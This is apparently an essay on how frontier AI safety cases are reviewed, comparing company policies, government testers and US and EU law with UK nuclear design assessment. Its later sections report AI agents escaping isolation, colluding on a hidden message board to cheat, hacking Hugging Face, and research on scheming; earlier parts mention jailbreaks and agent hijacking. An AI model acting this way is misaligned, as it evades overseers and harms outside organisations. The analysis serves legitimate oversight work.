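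Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to the Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic, but METR could not have required the pause.

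### Who controls the reviewers

METR's freedom to publish has varied between agreements. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's shorter October review of the August report's section on sabotage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal report.

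Anthropic announced better terms that month. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted content. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

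Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs permission to publish.

The companies still choose their reviewers and decide how much to show them, so a reviewer who annoys a developer may not be invited back. A GDA vendor can't take its design to another British nuclear regulator if it dislikes the findings.

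METR did not need the participating companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that the pilot behind the report "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests some models before release. It mainly attacks the model rather than assessing a written argument that the model is safe. It has no legal power to block a release, and developers take part voluntarily, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart.

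Both bodies have found serious faults. AISI found universal jailbreaks within hours when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These are ways round a model's safeguards that work across many requests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI.

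Like ONR's confirmatory analysis, these tests are useful because they don't depend on the developer's description of its safeguards. But a model can withstand every attack the testers try and still have a weak safety case, and AISI has no public standard for how many failed attacks are enough to pass.

The US government has restricted releases more directly. In summer 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released it publicly about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government. Officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of national security concerns about their hacking abilities.

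So officials can hold up a release even without a formal approval system. But neither the company nor the public has a standard like ONR's for judging the decision, and a developer can't prepare a case properly without knowing what would satisfy the government.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

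A provider can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets these duties. Under the code, it sends the European Commission's AI Office a general safety framework and a Model Report on each new model, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The Model Report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable. The provider must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. It publishes summaries of the framework and Model Reports only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

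Like GDA, the code makes the company argue its case to a public authority. But the code lets the company propose the criteria for acceptable risk, whereas ONR sets its own.

Providers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. If it has serious concerns, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

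This power lets the Commission stop a developer within the EU, but the Commission has to find a reason to intervene, and by then people may have been using the model for months. ONR, by contrast, can withhold permission for construction until the company has made its case.

### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but does not set a required level of safety. Nobody in the state government approves the framework or the model.

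The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The maximum EU fine for the same developer would be $1.5 billion.

Mandatory publication helps outsiders notice when a required document is missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI might have broken the law by releasing its Grok 4.5 model without a transparency report.

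A company can also choose which promises to make under the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls this framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. SB 53 obliges a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not be illegal.

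New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar publication duties. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped this ban, which was the bill's only means of keeping a model off the market.

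Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits will be less useful if they check only whether a company followed its own protocol, because a company with a very weak protocol could still get a clean report.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have private bodies designated by the Attorney General certify AI models. Certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. It would be a formal acceptance decision, but developers would look for the certifier most likely to approve their models unless the state supervised the certifiers closely.

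Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement in September 2026 to undergo independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and create an emergency power to shut systems down. As thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would also permanently override state laws on the subject. If the federal official in charge chose not to enforce the act, the states could not step in.

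### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out bills and the Illinois audits, which have not started.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who reads | Standard | What the public sees | Who can stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its leaders, board and trust; sometimes outside reviewers | Anthropic's own thresholds | Redacted Risk Reports and most outside reviews | Anthropic |
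| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Its Safety Advisory Group and leaders | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Findings released with new models | OpenAI |
| UK AISI testing | No safety case; AISI tests the model | AISI | No public pass mark | Selected results | AISI has no power to |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | AI Office | Legal duties; developer's own criteria for acceptable risk | Summaries, where needed | The Commission, within the EU |
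| California SB 53 | Developer | The public; a state office for internal risks | Developer's own framework | Framework and transparency reports | No state body; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | The public and a new state office | Developer's own framework | Framework and reports on models | No state body; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Each company | External auditor and board committee | Voluntary commitments | No legal duty to publish | The company |
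| GDA | Vendor | ONR and the environmental regulators | Safety Assessment Principles, ALARP and best available techniques | Edited safety case, Observations, Issues and assessment reports | ONR can refuse a DAC and, separately, permission to build |

GDA is voluntary too, but vendors know that ONR will later decide whether anyone may build the plant. No licensing authority will ask Anthropic how it dealt with METR's criticism.

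None of the AI arrangements in force produces graded public notices of shortfalls. Readers of METR's reviews have to work out from the prose that an unsupported conclusion matters more than a request for extra analysis. The company also has no public deadline for responding, and the reviewer doesn't formally close an issue once satisfied.

No outside body formally decides whether to accept a developer's safety case, either. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model, but if it does nothing, the public can't tell whether its staff found the case convincing or haven't finished reading it. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

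Reviewers of frontier AI have only a partial equivalent of a frozen reference version. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a fixed coverage date, and the EU and Californian reports each concern a particular model. Reviewers therefore know what each document describes, but developers can change a safeguard or move on to a new model without the reviewers' agreement. METR's review of models as of 15 July appeared 113 days after that date, by which time METR had published an evaluation of the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

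## What would a staged review of a frontier AI safety protocol look like?

In a staged review, a developer would set out its safety argument for a particular model, and outside reviewers would examine that argument in increasing depth before the model's general release. Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, but the staged review described below is an illustration based on GDA's structure, not a published proposal.

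### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process. The developer writes a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. A reviewer, typically independent, examines it. The case then goes to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. The system is assumed to be unsafe unless the case shows otherwise.

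A protocol covers all of a company's most capable models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that in a safety case, the developer must show that it followed its protocol and also justify the protocol itself. Suppose a protocol allows the release of any model that scores below 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that scores 40% meets this rule, but the developer must also explain why a model that scored 49% would be safe enough.

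In their example, the developer must show that its model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. ONR's objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people uses the same frequency. AI developers don't have failure records like those for pumps and valves to estimate such a small risk, so the example relies on an "inability argument" that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them. Once a model has those capabilities, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

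Companies could use safety cases for their own decisions, with one team writing the case and another reviewing it. Governments could begin by requiring developers to submit cases without taking the power to block releases, which would give officials practice at reading them. Later, a regulator could use the cases to judge whether a developer had done enough to reduce risk. Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI because a few well-funded companies hold most of the expertise, and nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make the models safe. But outsiders find a long, partly confidential argument harder to check than a public rule, and officials who depend on developers for information may become too sympathetic to them.

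Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that work on frontier AI has focused almost entirely on what a model can do, without considering where people will use it. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) safety case has four connected parts, covering the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system around the model, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. They note that a model cannot produce a biological weapon by itself. Someone with hostile intentions and the necessary resources has to use it, so the danger also depends on who has access and what else they have. They cite a 2025 report in which AISI also says that frontier safety cases should cover more than the technical system.

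Both papers acknowledge that there is little strong evidence that safety cases work. British nuclear operators adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and six decades of use have not settled whether they are effective. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners are not neutral about their own methods.

### From GDA to AI

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages that differ in who handles the safety case, while GDA's steps differ in how deeply the regulators examine it. An AI review could use both distinctions and include counterparts to most parts of GDA.

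| In GDA | In a review of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Requesting party | The developer, which writes the case and pays for the review |
| Scope agreement | The dangers, models and uses that the reviewers will assess |
| Generic site envelope | Assumed users, tools and routes of access |
| Design Reference Point | A fixed version of the model, safeguards and thresholds |
| Generic safety case | The protocol and the safeguards that several models share |
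| Site-specific case | One model in one deployment |
| Step 2 | A search for faults that would rule out release |
| Step 3 | A detailed look at selected test records, conversations and code |
| Queries, Observations and Issues | The same three grades, with public deadlines for the two higher ones |
| Interim DAC | Acceptance with listed problems, and no general release until the developer resolves them |
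| Assessment Findings | Work that the team or company deploying the model must do later |

Dividing the case into generic and specific parts would save the most work. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. They could share a generic case and most of their test results, but they would still need separate specific cases because Fable is for general use and Mythos is only for approved users.

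Anthropic already uses its assessment of one model to draw conclusions about another. Its February Risk Report focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and covered other models in separate sections. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) argues that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Since Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research, Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach them either.

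This is efficient, but any mistake about Opus 5.5 would carry over to Sonnet 5.5, much as a wrong source term for the UK ABWR would have affected its shielding. A model can also be weaker overall but stronger in one respect. Anthropic used only automated tests to check the small Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks. Haiku beat the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one biology test, though Anthropic explained that it struggled to apply this skill to design work. Reviewers should ask for an explanation of every such exception before they accept a comparison between models.

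### Freezing the model and the rules

The frozen reference version would have to include the developer's thresholds as well as its model and filters. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August Risk Report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may significantly help such people but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

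The new wording may describe the danger better, since many tools significantly help a scientist without replacing one. But it also sets a threshold that is harder for a model to cross. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi complains that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Under a frozen reference version, the developer could still propose new wording during the review, but it would have to justify the change and report how the model scored under both versions. The reviewers could then see whether the model had become safer or the test had become easier to pass.

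The acceptance would also need an expiry condition. GDA's ten-year period would be far too long, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. When the model's capabilities exceed this allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

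### The steps and the notices

In Step 1, the reviewers would agree the scope, record the reference version and check how the developer organises its testing, including who can overrule the testers and whether anyone outside the team checks its work.

In Step 2, reviewers would look for faults that more detailed evidence could not fix. For example, a threshold might leave out the main danger, or the safeguards might not cover an important group of users. Reviewers should find these faults before they spend weeks reading test records.

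In Step 3, the reviewers would read selected evidence in full. They might pick ten of the conversations in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and check whether the developer's summary described them fairly. They would also run some tests themselves, as AISI does now.

METR's objections to Anthropic's February argument about automated research can illustrate how the grades might apply. They come from a real review of a risk report, although METR did not grade them.

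- Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This could be a Query, because a correction might be enough.
- METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people give unreliable answers to similar surveys. This would be an Observation, because Anthropic would need new evidence.
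- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it fully automated it. This might be an Issue, because a whole part of the danger was missing.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Under GDA's rules, this agreement would not close the notices. ONR took the same approach to the ABWR's source terms.

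Under a staged review with formal closure, a criticism that the developer accepts could also stay open, with a public deadline, until the developer had dealt with it. This could have applied to the August Risk Report. Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a draft, and in 24 minutes the model produced three main criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, but published the report anyway.

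An AI reviewer can read far more than a human inspector, which might reduce the need for sampling. But a model built by the developer under review is not independent, and it may share blind spots with the models whose risks it is assessing.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 should count as reaching its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. The table sets out the argument in Anthropic's summary.

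| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model may significantly help someone with a basic technical background, so it needs matching safeguards | The model does not cross the threshold |
| Argument | It is broadly as capable as earlier models that Anthropic cautiously treated in this way | Its weaknesses prevent it from replacing scarce human experts |
| Evidence | Comparison with earlier models | Results similar to those of Mythos 5.1, and attempts by experts to get useful help |
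| Safeguards | Filters that work in real time | Wider limits on biology research that could serve good or harmful purposes |

These are different kinds of argument. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that the model is dangerous, so safety depends on the filters. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to be fully confident whether any model crossed this threshold. With this assumption, Anthropic avoids a difficult argument about how much the model helps, but any gap in the filters becomes more serious.

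Anthropic uses an inability argument for novel weapons. The experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that non-expert users did not notice. Anthropic still applies the wider biology limits, so the public would have some protection if the judgement about the model's abilities were wrong.

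In the example, Anthropic asks for a review of only the chemical and biological risks from the general release of Opus 5.5. In Step 1, the reviewers freeze the model version, the filters and the wording of both thresholds. They also ask for a list of every way people can access the model, including customers' software, cloud services and the platforms where contractors rate its answers.

The four notices below are invented. Reviewers with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence might find that some of them already have good answers.

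### The Issue: do the filters cover everyone?

Step 2 might produce an Issue because of a fault that Anthropic disclosed in August. Its filters against biological misuse had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk, and the company later raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

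Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read all of the remaining 62 but only 30 of the 378 safeguard tests. If four of those 378 had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. The search would also have missed any dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

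The fault was over before Opus 5.5 came out. But Anthropic said that finding it had made other, similar problems more likely in its view. A plausible Issue would read:

> Anthropic relies on its filters to make Claude Opus 5.5 safe for general release. It has not shown that they run on every route by which people can use the model, or that staff would quickly find out if the filters stopped running. Anthropic should identify every route, provide evidence that the filters work on each, and justify how often staff will check them.

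Like ONR, the reviewers would leave Anthropic to find the solution. It could, for example, send harmless test requests that ought to trigger the filters through every route each day. A filter, like a reactor's standby valve, can stop working without anyone noticing, so the same formula (failure rate times test interval, divided by two) gives the share of the time it is out of action. At a made-up rate of one failure every ten years, annual tests would leave a route unprotected 5% of the time on average. Daily tests would reduce this to about 0.014%, if staff repaired each fault as soon as they found it.

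If Anthropic could immediately produce a complete list and recent test results, a Query would have been enough. An Issue is warranted only if the list doesn't exist or nobody has tested the routes, because the safety case covering known weapons would then lack its main support.

### The Query: what happens if a filter fails?

No filter catches everything, so in Step 3 the reviewers would ask about the requests that get through. A plausible Query would read:

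> If the filters missed a series of harmful requests, how much more likely would someone with a basic technical background be to succeed? What evidence supports your answer?

This asks for information and doesn't accuse Anthropic of a mistake. Its summary says the model may help "significantly", which could mean it makes success 50% more likely or ten times as likely. The difference matters because a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests may be adequate in the first case but not in the second.

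### The Observation: a trial that is too small and too old

Suppose Anthropic replied that the help would be modest and cited a randomized trial. Its published summary of the Opus 5.5 judgement does not make this argument, but other developers may well be tempted to, because it is the largest public trial of its kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of making a virus.

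AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers combined the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

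So AI might have made people less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. If the logarithm of the true ratio follows a bell curve, this interval implies roughly a 13% chance that AI more than doubled the success rate. The same approximation gives about an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the researchers' 85.5%. A protocol that counted a doubling as "significant help" could not use this trial to show that a model was below the threshold.

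The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference.

A larger trial would help. The width of an interval like this shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If the best estimate stayed at 1.42, bringing the top of the interval down to 2 would take about

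153 × [ln(2.62 / 1.42) / ln(2 / 1.42)]² ≈ 490 people.

Even this number may be too small, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. Recruiting more people to do the same five tasks would not remove it.

The trial's age is a separate problem, because it ended in August 2025, 13 months before the release of Opus 5.5. Participants spent most of their time with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. They also had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A newer model or a more skilled user might do better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk.

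The reviewers should not simply dismiss the trial, however. It measured what people could do in a real laboratory, and it suggests that high scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. It is also good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The trouble is that Anthropic's imagined reply needs a more precise claim about a newer model. An Observation might therefore read:

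> The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it tested models more than a year older than Claude Opus 5.5. Provide sufficiently precise evidence that applies to this model, or show that the safeguards are sufficient without relying on the claim that the model's help would be modest. Agree a plan for this work within three weeks.

Anthropic could run a new trial, combine several smaller kinds of evidence, or drop the claim. Dropping it would probably be quickest. Anthropic would then assume that the model gives substantial help and show that the filters, account checks and monitoring are good enough anyway. EDF and Areva did something similar when they lowered their reliability claims for the UK EPR's software and added a separate backup.

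### The finding carried forward: new tools

For novel weapons, the reviewers would focus on the expert tests, because most of the argument depends on them. They would ask how many experts took part, what tools the model had, whether the same people had tested Mythos 5.1, and how Anthropic decided that the weaknesses were large enough. For automated research, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal engineering test, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. The summary gives no similar margin for novel weapons, so the reviewers would have to look for one in the full test records.

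Suppose the evidence is sufficient for the version that Anthropic wants to release. One of the weaknesses was that the model relied on abstracts. It may be possible to reduce this weakness without changing the model at all, by connecting it to a library of complete papers. Anthropic can't test every such combination in advance, because customers choose many of the tools. This makes it suitable for a finding that somebody else resolves later:

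> Before connecting Claude Opus 5.5 to scientific libraries or specialist biology software that the expert tests did not include, the deployer must have experts repeat the relevant tests with those tools.

The finding would be inappropriate if Anthropic had tested the model without the search tools that ordinary users already have. The evidence for the general release would then be incomplete, and the reviewers would have to raise an Observation.

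If the Issue were still open at the end of Step 3, the reviewers could give Anthropic an interim acceptance. Anthropic could then give approved users access to the model through the routes where it had tested the filters, but would have to wait before opening the others. Once Anthropic had closed the Issue and the Observation, the reviewers would issue a full acceptance for the frozen version, with the finding attached. Anthropic could then reuse the accepted generic case for Sonnet 5.5, whose reviewers would mainly need to examine the differences.

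### What could start without a new law

GDA is voluntary, and most of this process could also begin with a contract between a developer and its reviewers. They could agree the scope, freeze a reference version, grade the objections and publish a date for each response. METR's work at Anthropic would mainly need to add the grades, the deadlines and formal closure. Several developers could also agree on common definitions, because an "Issue" is of little use to readers if each reviewer means something different by it.

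Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for such a review under the company's existing policy. As of mid-August 2026, the Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, according to The Next Web. The European Commission could use similar grades when it requests documents from developers under its current powers, although confidentiality rules may limit what it can publish.

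A developer could also promise not to release a model widely while an Issue is open. Its leaders could later remove that promise if it were only in an ordinary company policy. If the promise were in the safety framework the developer publishes under California's SB 53, breaking it could lead to a penalty, but the developer could still revise the framework before a difficult release.

Governments would need new legislation to require every frontier developer to undergo review, including those that would not volunteer, and to stop companies from replacing reviewers whose findings they dislike. Most governments would also need it to make a reviewer's refusal binding.

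## Where does the comparison with reactors fail, and can the failures be repaired?

The comparison is weakest in two places. Nuclear inspectors can judge a safety case against settled physics and published principles, which AI reviewers mostly lack. And if a reactor vendor skips GDA, ONR will still assess the design when somebody applies for a licence, whereas an AI developer can avoid outside review entirely. AI models also change much faster than reactors and can do harm before release, but reviewers could address much of this by splitting the review into smaller parts and starting earlier.

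### Models change faster than reviewers can read

GDA's three steps take about 48 months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, about 30 models could lead the index during a single GDA.

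This somewhat overstates the problem, because different companies have the best model at different times, and each company replaces its own best model less often than the overall leader changes. But even a two-year review would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model being reviewed.

The best reply is that reviewers could reuse a generic safety case for the protocol and the shared safeguards, and examine only what differs in each new model.

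Whether reviewers could keep up depends on how much changes. Suppose a full review takes R weeks, each new model forces the reviewers to repeat a fraction f of it, and the developer brings them a new model every N weeks. One team can keep up only if

f × R ≤ N.

METR's November review of Anthropic's argument about automated research appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. If a full review takes that long and a new model arrives every seven weeks, a review team has time to repeat about 44% of the work for each model. If every model needs a full review, the team falls another nine weeks behind with each release.

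Deciding what has changed is the hard part. When engineers replace a pump, they can trace which power supplies and calculations depend on it. Training a new model changes billions of numbers at once, and nobody can list the abilities that stayed the same. Reviewers would have to repeat most of the tests of the model's behaviour, and could reuse mainly their findings about the safeguards and the company.

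Even those findings can go out of date. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated computers on which it ran its models, but that some of the models found a way out in July 2026. When reviewers accept a safeguard, they should therefore record how capable an attacker it has withstood. The acceptance would not cover a more capable model, just as a reactor's generic site envelope does not cover a site with stronger earthquakes. The reviewers would have to test the safeguard again for that model.

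Developers also have some control over the pace. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. A company that can wait for its own checks could wait a few weeks for an outside reviewer's, though it will be less willing if its rivals don't wait. AI development moves too fast for GDA's timetable, but a staged review is still possible unless each new model is so different that little of the earlier work still applies.

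### A model can do harm before its release

A reactor design can't hurt anyone, so regulators can safely spend four years examining it before the reactor is built. An AI model starts running during training, so it can cause harm before it is released. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests, and OpenAI had never intended to release the main model responsible.

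OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data.

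Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had kept on separate machines, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

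The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left its first message for others during training. A team at OpenAI noticed messages and unauthorised internet access later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know that the message board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

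If a review could start only when OpenAI asked to release the model, it would never have started. Other incidents support the same conclusion. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, all from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI cautioned that the cases do not show how often its models behave like this.

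The obvious repair is to move the review to before training, or at least before the company's own staff use the model. Reviewers would have no finished model to test at the start of training, but they could examine how the model would be isolated and monitored, and who has the authority to stop a training run.

In July, they would have found that OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but was not running them on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but a reviewer could have asked beforehand which tests were running without monitors.

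ONR's legally binding hold points are a closer counterpart to this than GDA is. An AI developer could likewise have to get its reviewers' agreement before training, at agreed points during training, before staff use the model, and before release.

OpenAI has adopted a version of this without the outside reviewers. It now divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. But the July attack happened during the research stage, before the first review. Protection during research still depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI has strengthened both, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

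Outsiders can check this kind of protection. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

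A checkpoint before internal use would also miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed in ways earlier tests had not captured while staff were using it for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. It had given the model to only a limited group at first, a sensible precaution whenever a model passes a checkpoint.

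Current law gives developers little reason to move the checkpoint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and EU law, applies to the company's released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading human oversight.

Moving the checkpoint would repair most of this failure, but a developer would still have to run a model to find out what it does, whereas inspectors can predict much of a reactor's behaviour from its drawings. The developer therefore has to choose safeguards for the first run without knowing how capable an attacker the model could be. Smaller training runs can reduce this uncertainty, though a larger model may have abilities that smaller models lack. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

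### Reviewers lack settled standards

ONR's inspectors judge a reactor against the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR has compared with International Atomic Energy Agency standards and western European regulators' guidance. These documents are based on well-established physics. For example, nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at about 6% of full power initially and about 0.5% after a day. Inspectors can use such figures to calculate how much water a backup system must supply. There is no comparable law for predicting how a model's dangerous abilities will grow with more training, or how often it will fail to follow its instructions.

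There is also no agreement about which dangers a safety case should cover. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that one earlier paper defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, while another covers a wider range of hazards, such as help with making weapons. Drawing on established safety engineering, they also compare the capability levels in developers' protocols to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial control systems. The engineers' levels tend to rest on industry standards, whereas each AI developer defines its own.

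One result shows how far AI evidence is from what a nuclear inspector would expect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported that a training method could reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model is scheming if it secretly pursues goals its users don't share.

This is a large improvement, but a safety case needs an estimate of how often a model would scheme in real use. A 1% rate across a million tasks would mean 10,000 cases. The true number could be much lower if the researchers chose situations that tempt models to scheme, or higher if the model detected the test and schemed less because of it. An engineer who measures a pump's flow at one pressure can calculate it at another, but nobody has an equivalent formula for calculating the rate of scheming in real use from test results.

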